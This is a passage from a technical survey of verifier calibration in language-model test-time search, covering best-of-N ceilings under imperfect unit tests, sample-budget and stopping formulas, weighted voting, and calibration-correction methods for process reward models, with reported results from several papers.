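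Rejections only delay the outcome. With unlimited samples, the chance that the accepted program is correct is therefore

ra / (ra + (1 − r)f).

The number of samples does not appear in the formula. If f is zero, as with a sound proof checker, the ceiling is 100%, and rejecting some correct solutions only adds time. If f is above zero, rejecting correct solutions also lowers the ceiling.

Stroebl and colleagues give values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. On the 58% of tasks that are easy for the model, the chance r that a single program is correct is 0.87, and the ceiling on accuracy from repeated sampling is 96%. On the other 42%, r is 0.13 and the ceiling is 37%. Overall, sampling can raise accuracy from 56% to at most 72%, so the model cannot match a stronger one that gets more than 72% right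 on its first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues checked this with extended versions of the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and the far more thorough extended tests determined which programs were really correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. The formula predicts much of the pattern without that explanation, because a lower r lowers the ceiling even when f is the same for every model.

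Sampling can also do harm before it reaches the ceiling if wrong programs carry a penalty. In the Llama example, a single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and on hard tasks most accepted programs are wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested.

The ceiling applies to systems that return the first program to pass. A system could instead collect many passing programs and return one that behaves as most of them do. On the easy tasks above, where 96% of accepted programs are correct, this would bring accuracy close to 100%. On the hard tasks, it would help only if the wrong programs failed in different ways. Stroebl and colleagues did not test such methods, or revising a program after it passes. Their experiments used tests written by people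 rather than by models.

Wang and colleagues extended the argument to mathematics, replacing unit tests with a check of the final answer. They compared best-of-N on AIME with a perfect answer check, which succeeds whenever any of the N solutions has the right answer. The perfect check was far ahead when only the answers counted, but its lead was much smaller when people read the solutions, because many of the extra right answers came from faulty reasoning.

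## Which search decisions need a calibrated score

A verifier's training labels determine what its scores estimate, but a search doesn't always need those estimates to be accurate probabilities. Some decisions use only the order of the scores, and others depend on their size.

### Choosing among candidates for one question

Best-of-N and plain beam search keep the highest-scoring candidates, so any increasing transformation of the scores, such as squaring them, leaves their choices unchanged. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, propose a way to calibrate PRMs but concede that best-of-N and beam search don't need calibrated scores to rank candidates.

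Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a single question, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on how often the generator is right and on the verifier's ROC curve. This curve shows the shares of correct and wrong solutions that would pass at each possible threshold. An increasing transformation of the scores changes the thresholds but not the curve.

The result also covers a search that keeps sampling until a solution's score passes a threshold. If the generator is right with probability p, and the threshold passes a share T of correct solutions and F of wrong ones, the search needs on average

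1 / (Tp + F(1 − p))

samples. Suppose p is 0.3. A loose threshold that passes 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones takes 3.2 samples on average and gives 77% accuracy. A strict one that passes 50% and 2% takes 6.1 samples and gives 91%. The order of the scores determines which of these trades are available, but choosing between them requires knowing p, T and F.

### How many samples to draw

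If samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is correct reaches a target C when

(1 − p)^N ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number:

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

Park and colleagues use this formula to set a separate N for each question. For a target of 0.99 it gives:

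| Probability that one sample is correct | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 459 |

If the verifier reports 0.9 when a sample's true chance of being correct is 0.05, the search draws 2 samples instead of 90. The chance that at least one is correct is then 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The verifier may still correctly rank this question below an easier one that it scores at 0.95, but a correct ranking doesn't fix the number of samples. The opposite error, reporting 0.05 when the true chance is 0.9, adds 88 unnecessary samples but doesn't make the search less likely to find a correct answer.

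The p in this formula is the continuation value of the bare question, not the probability that a particular solution is correct. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much this difference matters in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. For each of 500 MATH problems, they predicted the probability that 64 samples from Qwen3-8B would include a correct answer. Predictions based on a perfect judgement of one sampled answer (1 if correct, 0 if not) had a root-mean-square error of 0.39. Predictions from a small probe trained to estimate the generator's success rate on the question had an error of 0.12. When a generator solves a problem about half the time, even a perfect judgement of one answer gives little information about its success rate.

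A calibrated estimate of p can still lead to too few samples. Suppose a verifier gives 0.5 to a group of questions, half of which the generator solves 95% of the time and half 5% of the time. The score is calibrated because half of all samples are correct, and the formula gives 7 samples for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. Seven samples almost always include a correct answer to an easy question, but do so only 30% of the time for a hard one, so the average is 65%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a real case in which 27% of single attempts at MATH problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct are correct. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

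Park and colleagues therefore train their verifier to predict a low quantile of p, such as a value that the true p exceeds 90% of the time, and use that quantile in the formula.

The formula also assumes perfect selection: if any sample is correct, the verifier finds it. Iyengar replaces this assumption with the verifier's error rates. Let a be the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the system returns a random accepted solution, its chance of success is

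(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

If the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, then for the hard question with p = 0.05, a is 0.045 and s is 0.0925. The 90 samples almost certainly include a correct solution, but the system returns one only 49% of the time, and more samples can't improve on this. Stroebl and colleagues derived the same limit, a/s, for unit tests.

### When to stop and when to abstain

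A search can also draw samples one at a time and decide after each whether another is worth its cost. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a classic problem called Pandora's box, in which each box costs c to open and contains an unknown reward. If the distribution of rewards is known, the best policy is to stop once a reward reaches the threshold τ at which

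average of max(reward − τ, 0) = c.

The left side is the average gain from opening one more box when the best reward so far is τ. The search compares this gain with a cost, so the size of the scores matters. Raw reward scores work poorly here because their scale varies widely from prompt to prompt, and a fixed threshold could accept nearly every response to one prompt and none to another. Kalayci and colleagues instead measure each reward against an estimate of the 99th percentile for the same prompt. On two sets of prompts for general assistants, their method matched the reward of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer samples.

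*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) converts each score to its rank, the probability that a new response to the same prompt would score lower. If the best response so far has rank u, one more sample raises the best rank by (1 − u)²/2 on average. If a sample is worth drawing only when this average gain exceeds 0.005, the search should stop at rank 0.9, which takes ten samples on average. This rule needs no probability of correctness, so stopping doesn't always require calibration. But the rule favours a response that is good compared with the generator's others, and it uses ten samples on average whether the question is easy or hopeless. Jacobson and colleagues point out that for mathematics or code, a rule based on rank doesn't maximise accuracy.

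Verifiers that only accept or reject can also end a search. On programming contest problems with public tests as the verifier, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted program succeeded about as often as a fixed plan and used 5% to 25% less of the budget. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a stricter rule for olympiad proofs. The search accepts a proof only if it passes all 16 judgements, eight from each of two versions of the model Nemotron-3-Ultra. In a test on 300 proofs, adding eight judgements from a more permissive version rejected only two more proofs, both correct. The paper argues that when a verifier ends the search, the balance between false acceptances and false rejections matters more than overall accuracy. A false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false rejection may only require another attempt.

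Some systems may also decline to answer. *Odds Law* (2026) applies Chow's rule, under which the system answers only if

cost of an error × probability of an error < cost of abstaining.

If the penalty is 4 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the verifier gives an answer a score of 0.9 but its true probability of being right is 0.6, the system will answer, with an expected penalty of 1.6 instead of the 1 for abstaining.

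A weaker condition than calibration is enough if the aim is only to answer the safest questions first. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that raising the score threshold for answering can't increase the error rate among answered questions, as long as higher-scored answers are, on average, at least as accurate as lower-scored ones. Such a score can be used to pick out the safest half of the questions, but it doesn't show whether the error rate in that half is acceptable. Developers can find a suitable threshold by testing on questions with known answers, without turning the scores into probabilities.

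A threshold found this way can fail in new conditions. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those from an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. Only 9 of the 19 did so after the threshold was reset for each Llama model to accept 90% of its correct answers. The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts. For a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, rejecting solutions that scored below 0.5 reduced success from 32.5% to 25.1% with only one attempt, because the agent had no other solution to use when a correct one was rejected. Stricter thresholds became useful with four or more attempts.

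### Dividing compute between questions

When many questions share a budget, the aim is usually to solve as many as possible. One more attempt at a question helps only if the first k attempts fail and the next succeeds, so its value is

p(1 − p)^k.

For a given k, this is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). The first attempt is worth most on the easiest question, but after several attempts the most valuable questions are those of intermediate difficulty:

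| Probability p | Value of the 4th attempt | Value of the 20th attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | below 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Ranking the questions by difficulty therefore doesn't show which ones are most valuable. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) estimates p from the disagreement among a few initial samples, then gives each remaining sample to the question where this value is highest.

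The formula for N in the previous part instead gives every question the same chance of success, so the hardest questions get the most samples. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested it as a way to divide a shared budget, using the true success rates. On benchmarks the generator mostly solved, it achieved 50% to 100% of the possible gain over an equal split. On hard benchmarks it achieved at most 13%, because it gave many samples to questions the generator was unlikely to solve. Accurate probabilities don't help much if they're used for the wrong goal. Park and colleagues acknowledge that giving the hardest questions the maximum budget may be too optimistic, and suggest abstaining or passing them to a stronger model instead.

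If a program can check each answer, the system can make one attempt at a time and update its estimate of p, the chance that an attempt at a given question succeeds. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. The chance that the next attempt succeeds starts at 0.275 and falls to about 0.07 after five failures. If the system can't tell the questions apart in advance, the best policy is to attempt the unsolved ones in turn. Bae also gave the system a related model's success rates on the same questions. At each turn, the system drew a plausible value of p for every question and attempted the question with the highest value. On the hardest set of problems, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27%.

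These starting estimates didn't have to be exact. Bae added noise to them and found that the gain over taking turns shrank as the estimates' rank correlation with the true success rates fell, and disappeared at a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4. Almost none of the gain remained if the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers.

Iyengar also finds that a planner can choose well despite large prediction errors. His method, SPLIT, predicts the success of different combinations of generators, sample counts and verifier calls, then picks the one with the highest prediction. The choice depends only on the differences between predictions, so an error shared by all of them doesn't change it. On MATH with a simulated verifier, the largest error among the predictions averaged 11.1 percentage points, yet the chosen combination was only 0.54 points less accurate than the best one.

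### Weighting votes

A score-weighted vote adds up scores, so their size affects the result even within one question. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weights. Suppose the samples contain m different answers, one of them correct. The generator gives the correct answer with probability p and each wrong one with probability (1 − p)/(m − 1). The solutions and their scores are independent once the correct answer is fixed. If a given answer is the correct one, every solution that reaches it counts as correct and all the others count as wrong. Comparing the probability of the observed answers and scores under each possibility gives every solution this weight:

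ln [Pr(score | correct) / Pr(score | wrong)] + ln [p(m − 1) / (1 − p)].

The best answer is the one whose solutions have the largest total weight. The first term of the weight measures the verifier's reliability. If a score is equally common among correct and wrong solutions, this term is zero and the score has no influence. The second term measures the generator's reliability and is positive only if the generator does better than a random choice among the m answers.

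The weight can be negative. With two answers and p = 0.6, the generator's term is 0.41. A score that is five times as common among wrong solutions as among correct ones contributes −1.61, so the total is −1.20. Three such solutions count three times as much against their answer as one does. In an ordinary weighted vote they would count in its favour, because even a score of 0.05 adds to the answer's total.

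If the scores are calibrated for the question at hand, Bayes' rule turns the weight into

ln [score / (1 − score)] + ln(m − 1),

which is negative for any score below 1/m. The generator's term disappears because a calibrated score already takes p into account. This rule relies on calibration far more than an ordinary weighted vote does. In the best-of-N example from the first section, three solutions with the correct answer 3 scored 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, and one with the answer 8 scored 0.90. The ordinary vote chose 3, but this rule gives 3 a total of −0.61 and 8 a total of 2.20. It would be the best rule if the 0.90 were accurate, but here it lets one overconfident score decide the vote.

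Kuang and colleagues therefore fitted the weights to real scores. They used 5 generators and 7 PRMs, which make 35 pairs, and set aside some questions with known answers, 1,000 from MATH and 100 from the 500-problem subset. For each pair they tried three kinds of weight:

- The first estimates the terms of the formula directly, using smoothed histograms of the scores of correct and wrong solutions.
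- The logit weight is ln[score/(1 − score)] − ln[b/(1 − b)].
- The linear weight is score − b.

The constant b is the score at which the weight changes sign, and it was set to the value that gave the most accurate votes. In the linear version, a negative b would have made every weight positive, but the best value was above zero for every generator.

Logit weights surpassed the accuracy of ordinary weighted voting with 21.3% of the computation on the 500-problem subset and 37.1% on MATH, averaged over the 35 pairs. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH with 32 solutions per question, averaged over the five generators. The weights in the last column were fitted to each test question using its correct answer, which a real system would not have.

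| PRM | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Ordinary weighted vote | Logit weights | Weights fitted with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-PRM800K, 7B | 51.3 | 55.8 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 60.8 | 55.8 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 65.8 |
| Llama3.1-PRM-Mistral, 8B | 57.2 | 55.8 | 58.2 | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| Skywork-PRM, 1.5B | 64.0 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 64.6 | 67.3 |

The gain depends on the PRM, and there was no gain with the first one. Best-of-N also remained better for some generator-verifier pairs. With Mistral-7B as the generator, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the verifier and 112 solutions per question on the smaller test, best-of-N reached 40.0%, compared with 38.0% for logit weights.

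The direct estimates, which follow the theory most closely, usually did worse than the simpler formulas. They depend on the generator's success rate on each question, and for most PRMs the estimate of that rate was off by more than 0.2 on average. The best weights also varied widely between questions, but each fitted formula applies the same weights to every question.

A score can be well calibrated across questions without improving a vote among the answers to one question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score that matches the generator's success rate on each question. Every answer to a question gets the same score, so weighting the votes by it doesn't change which answer wins.

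They also tested four ways for a generator to rate its own answers, using nine models and four benchmarks. The table shows the calibration error, how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question, and how many fewer samples a weighted vote of ten samples used than an unweighted vote with the same accuracy.

| Source of the score | Calibration error | Correct answer scored higher | Samples saved |
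|---|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated rating, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the solution's text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the verdict "1" | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score saved the fewest samples, and scores that better distinguished between answers to the same question saved more. The size of the scores also mattered, since rescaling the probability of the verdict "1" with a constant tuned on separate questions raised the saving from 32% to 46% without changing the order of the scores.

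## How far scores are from true success rates, and what correction achieves

Stopping rules and sample budgets depend on the size of a verifier's scores, so they go wrong when the scores are far from the generator's actual success rates. Researchers measure this gap by running rollouts from many prefixes and comparing each prefix's score with the share of its rollouts that succeed.

### Two measures of the gap

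The **Brier score** looks at each prefix separately:

Brier score = average of (score − success rate)².

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) compares averages. Researchers sort the prefixes into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and calculate

ECE = sum over bins of (share of prefixes in the bin) × |average score − average success rate|.

Lower is better for both. The table applies them to four prefixes and two verifiers, with ten bins:

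| | True success rate | Constant verifier | Varying verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Prefix 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Prefix 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Prefix 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.100 |

The constant verifier gives all four prefixes the same score, their average success rate. They land in one bin, where the average score and the average success rate match, so its ECE is zero even though it is useless for search. The varying verifier ranks the prefixes perfectly but has a worse ECE because its scores are all slightly too high. A low ECE therefore means little without a second measure such as the Brier score.

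Rollouts only estimate the success rate, and the noise in those estimates raises the Brier score. With eight rollouts per prefix, the noise adds q(1 − q)/8 on average, where q is the true continuation value, or at most about 0.03. Even a verifier that predicted every q exactly would therefore not score zero.

### Six generators before and after correction

Park and colleagues measured both errors for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels. They used six generators with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of these generators, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, reason at length before answering. Each generator wrote eight solutions per question, then eight rollouts from every prefix of each solution. The test questions were the 500 problems in MATH500, a standard subset of MATH, and the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025.

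To correct the scores, they collected rollouts in the same way on 500 other MATH problems and fine-tuned a small part of the PRM to predict quantiles of the success rate. For the quantile β, a prediction r and a measured success rate p, the training loss is

β · (p − r) if the prediction is too low, and (1 − β) · (r − p) if it is too high.

With β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high has a loss of 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low has a loss of only 0.02. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the prediction is low enough that the true rate exceeds it 90% of the time. With β = 0.5, errors of the same size in either direction have the same loss, and the best prediction is the median. The corrected PRM outputs the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and the next table uses the median.

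| Generator | ECE on MATH500, before | After | ECE on AIME, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Before correction, most of the error came from scores that were too high. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, such scores accounted for 97% of the Brier score. Correction lowered it from 0.414 to 0.069.

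Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst for weaker generators and harder questions. The MATH500 figures support the part about generators, since the two Llama models have the largest errors. On AIME, however, the scores were furthest off for R1-Qwen-7B, which solves more of the problems than any other model (14% in a single attempt).

The smallest error in the table, 0.004, is the weakest evidence of good calibration. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, so a verifier that scored every prefix 0 would do about as well.

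Part of the uncorrected error arises because the PRM's scores are compared with a different quantity from the one it was trained to predict. Zhang and colleagues trained it to judge whether steps are correct, while Park and colleagues compare its scores with the chance of reaching a correct final answer from each step, which can be near zero even after a correct step. The correction therefore converts judgments of step correctness into estimates of eventual success, as well as removing overconfidence.

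### Why simple rescaling fails on new question types

The standard way to calibrate a model is **temperature scaling**, which adjusts all scores with a single constant T, chosen on questions with known answers:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln[score / (1 − score)].

Temperature scaling lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.75 with T = 2 and to 0.55 with T = 10. No positive T can bring it below 0.50, so temperature scaling can't correct a high score on a problem that the generator solves 14% of the time.

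Two flexible methods for correcting scores are *histogram binning*, which replaces each score with the average success rate of its bin, and *isotonic regression*, which fits a curve from scores to success rates that never decreases. But both give equal scores equal corrections. Suppose that prefixes scoring 0.90 succeed 80% of the time on MATH and 20% on AIME. A correction fitted to MATH turns 0.90 into 0.80 on both, which is still 0.60 too high on AIME.

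Park and colleagues found that such methods often helped with weak generators like Llama-3.2-1B, whose prefixes the PRM consistently overrated, but usually failed on AIME. Their fine-tuned PRM can do better because it processes the question and steps again, so it can lower a score of 0.90 more on a hard problem than on an easy one.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* separates two causes of the error:

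score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂),

where q₁ is the success rate of the generator that produced the training labels and q₂ that of the generator used in the search. If a prefix scores 0.95, the labelling generator succeeds from it 90% of the time and the searching generator 60%, then 0.05 of the error comes from the PRM and 0.30 from the change of generator.

The same paper tested the simple methods on four benchmarks of questions with images. It fitted them to rollouts from InternVL3-8B, the generator used in the test, so a change of generator could not explain a failure. The average ECE was 0.290 with temperature scaling, 0.280 with isotonic regression and 0.297 with histogram binning, all worse than the 0.257 of an uncorrected PRM trained on somewhat more data. Park and colleagues' quantile method reached 0.187.

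### Adaptive sampling with corrected scores

Park and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose how many solutions to sample for each question. They put the 10% quantile for the question alone into the sample-size formula from the previous section, with a target of 0.99 and a limit of 64 samples. They then used the original PRM to pick the best solution, so correction affected only the number of solutions to choose from. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500.

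| Generator | One attempt | Best-of-64 | Adaptive, uncorrected | Adaptive, corrected | Budget used with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 34% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 31% |

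Without correction, the PRM scored almost every bare question so highly that the formula set the number of samples to one. The average on MATH500 was 1.04 samples, which left almost nothing to choose from and lost the whole gain from search. This average was the same for all six generators because the original PRM's score for a bare question doesn't depend on which generator will answer it. With correction, the search kept between 68% and 95% of the gain of best-of-64 and used about four times as many samples on the hardest level of MATH as on the easiest.

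On AIME the corrected scores were low, so the search used 91% to 100% of the budget. Compared with fixed best-of-64, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0% for R1-Qwen-7B and from 18.3% to 12.2% for R1-Llama-8B, but rose from 11.7% to 18.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Such large changes are hard to attribute to the few samples saved. For Llama-3.2-1B, the adaptive search used all 64 samples on every question, making it the same procedure as best-of-64, yet the two results were 1.7% and 0%, a difference of one problem out of 60. The adaptive results average 100 trials per question, while the best-of-64 figures are whole numbers of solved problems, so chance probably explains much of the rest.

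Results with a second PRM, from Math-Shepherd, weaken the case for correction on MATH500. Its uncorrected scores were less extreme and led to about 5.5 samples per question. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the generator, they gave 84.4% accuracy using 8.5% of the sample budget, compared with 83.5% using 10.5% for the corrected scores and 84.6% for fixed best-of-64. Correction helped the weakest generator, Llama-3.2-1B, raising accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3%, but it used more than seven times as many samples. A few samples per question can capture much of the gain, even when the scores used to choose the number of samples are poor.

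Park and colleagues also prove that a search with a target success probability of C succeeds with probability at least C(1 − b) if the true success rate exceeds the predicted quantile with probability 1 − b. For a target of 0.99 and b = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.89. The proof assumes an unlimited budget, a verifier that always picks a correct solution if there is one, and test questions of the same kind as those used for correction. The experiments don't meet all of these conditions, because they limit the search to 64 samples and the AIME questions differ in kind from those used for correction.

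The same formula can set the width of a beam search. Suppose the search keeps eight prefixes and the lowest predicted quantile among them is 0.2. The formula then gives 21 samples in total, so the search samples three continuations of each prefix instead of the usual eight. On MATH500, this version stayed within 1.2 points of fixed beam search for the four generators that don't reason at length, using 58% to 99% of the generation budget. For R1-Llama-8B, it reached 85.4% with 40% of the budget, while fixed beam search reached 70.2%. But fixed beam search did unusually badly with that generator; best-of-64 reached 82.4%. Park and colleagues ran each beam search once and pruned only every fifth step to save time.

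### Correction by optimal transport

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of the quantile method. The method can output only the quantiles chosen before training, and because it fits each one separately, the 90% quantile can come out lower than the 80% quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution.

Their alternative uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, preserving the order minimizes the movement. Suppose the verifier's scores are 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the success rates in such cases are 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70. The optimal map sends 0.80 to 0.10, 0.85 to 0.20, 0.90 to 0.40 and 0.95 to 0.70.

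Ma and colleagues train a pair of neural networks to produce such a map from the PRM's hidden state, so prefixes with the same score can receive different corrections. The structure of the networks ensures that the map never decreases. The map gives a full range of plausible success rates for each prefix, and the search can use any quantile without retraining.

The search can then average over this range instead of relying on one number. It takes the smallest N for which

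average of [1 − (1 − p)^N] ≥ C,

where the average covers the plausible values of p. In the earlier example of questions that the generator solves either 95% or 5% of the time, this gives 77 samples for a target of 0.99, instead of 7.

With the same Qwen PRM and the same six generators, optimal transport reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH problems and 52% on AIME. Ma and colleagues built a version of the quantile method for comparison, which reduced ECE by 47% and 25%. The MATH figures include questions used to train the corrections, so the AIME figures are the better test. Optimal transport's advantage on AIME came mostly from the weaker generators. For Llama-3.2-1B, ECE was 0.088 with optimal transport and 0.514 with quantiles, but for R1-Qwen-7B the two methods were nearly equal.

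These results don't agree with those of Park and colleagues. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the two papers report:

| | Uncorrected | Quantile method | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, Park and colleagues | 0.508 | 0.069 | not tested |
| ECE, Ma and colleagues | 0.770 | 0.433 | 0.423 |
| Brier score, Park and colleagues | 0.414 | 0.069 | not tested |
| Brier score, Ma and colleagues | 0.716 | 0.301 | 0.295 |

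Different implementations probably explain part of the gap between the quantile results. Park and colleagues fine-tuned layers inside the PRM and used three quantiles, while Ma and colleagues trained a single new layer on top of the PRM's unchanged hidden states and used 11. Ma and colleagues therefore compared optimal transport with a weaker form of the quantile method, and their results don't show that it beats the original.

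The gap between the two papers' uncorrected results remains unexplained, even though Greenewald is an author of both. Ma and colleagues used the same PRM as Park and colleagues, and the rollout data that Park and colleagues had published. Different bins can't be the whole cause, because the Brier scores also differ and don't depend on bins. Either the PRM gave different scores, perhaps because the text was formatted differently, or the averages cover the prefixes differently.

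In adaptive best-of-N, uncorrected scores again kept the budget in a narrow range. With optimal transport, accuracy rose smoothly as the budget grew, and R1-Qwen-7B came close to its highest MATH500 accuracy with about a tenth of the maximum budget. More samples should raise accuracy anyway, so this result shows that the method can control the budget, but not that it uses samples better than a fixed N equal to its average budget.

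Ma and colleagues acknowledge that correction cannot repair a PRM that ranks solutions poorly. Park and colleagues' results with a third PRM, ReasonEval-7B, illustrate this. With R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, a single attempt was right 75.6% of the time, but using ReasonEval to choose among 64 attempts lowered this to 62.8%. Adaptive sampling with corrected scores raised it to 70.2%, but only because it gave the PRM fewer solutions to choose from.

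Correction can also make scores worse. For the Math-Shepherd PRM on AIME, optimal transport raised ECE from 0.220 to 0.550 with R1-Qwen-7B and by 48% on average. A plausible explanation is that Math-Shepherd's scores on AIME were less inflated before correction, and a correction learned on MATH problems did not carry over. Poor ranking is an unlikely explanation, since Math-Shepherd did slightly better than the Qwen PRM in Park and colleagues' best-of-64 test on AIME with R1-Qwen-7B.

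### Predicting how reliable each score is

BetaPRM, the verifier introduced in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, outputs two numbers for each prefix: the estimated success probability μ and a concentration κ, which expresses how reliable that estimate is. Together they define a *beta distribution*, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1, with standard deviation

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

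Two prefixes can both score 0.60, with σ = 0.22 if κ is 4 and σ = 0.05 if κ is 99.

An ordinary PRM learns to match the share of successful rollouts, while BetaPRM learns to assign a high probability to the observed number of successes. Suppose the predicted mean success rate μ is 0.60 and the generator runs 16 rollouts. If 10 succeed, the concentrated estimate (κ = 99) gives that count a probability of 18%, and the spread-out one (κ = 4) gives it 9%. If only 4 succeed, the probabilities are 0.6% and 4%. Training therefore rewards a high κ when μ is close to the observed share and penalises it when μ is far off. A further term in the loss increases that penalty.

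This training needs the number of successes for each prefix, which most public datasets leave out. The experiments therefore use VisualPRM400K-v1.1, a set of questions with images that provides counts from 16 rollouts. In best-of-16 on four benchmarks, BetaPRM ranked solutions by their average μ, minus a penalty for steps with a high σ. Across four base models, its average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than that of an ordinary PRM trained from the same base model. The penalty size and σ threshold were chosen from 15 combinations, while the ordinary PRM had no such settings to tune. BetaPRM was about as good as the ordinary PRM at finding wrong steps.

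The search can also use σ to decide when to stop:

1. The generator writes four solutions, and the search gives each a score S, its average of μ − 0.5σ, and an uncertainty U, its average σ.
2. The search stops if the leader's S − 0.3U is higher than every rival's S + 0.3U. A leader with S = 0.85 and U = 0.10 has a lower limit of 0.82, which beats a rival with S = 0.75 and U = 0.20, whose upper limit is 0.81.
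3. Otherwise, it takes the rival with the highest upper limit and cuts it off before the first step that looks bad, or before the most uncertain step if none does. The generator writes four new endings from there.
4. The search repeats the test, up to 16 solutions in total.

With the stopping rule, the method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-16 using BetaPRM and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate. Without the rule, it was usually slightly less accurate than ordinary best-of-16, possibly because the extra solutions gave an imperfect verifier more chances to choose badly.

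To test whether the learned reliability was necessary, the researchers ran the same procedure with an ordinary PRM and used √(μ(1 − μ)) as its uncertainty. Accuracy was 0.7 to 3.6 points lower, and the procedure usually used more tokens. But the test replaced the whole PRM, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from worse estimates of μ rather than from the missing κ.

The paper reports no ECE or Brier score for BetaPRM. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* reports both for a version trained with the official code. BetaPRM was worse calibrated than an ordinary PRM (average ECE of 0.286 vs. 0.257) but chose better solutions in best-of-16 (55.7% accuracy vs. 55.0%). The pattern was the same with a second generator, although the accuracy gain was only 0.1 points. Knowing which scores to distrust can therefore help selection even when the scores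 are further from the true success rates.

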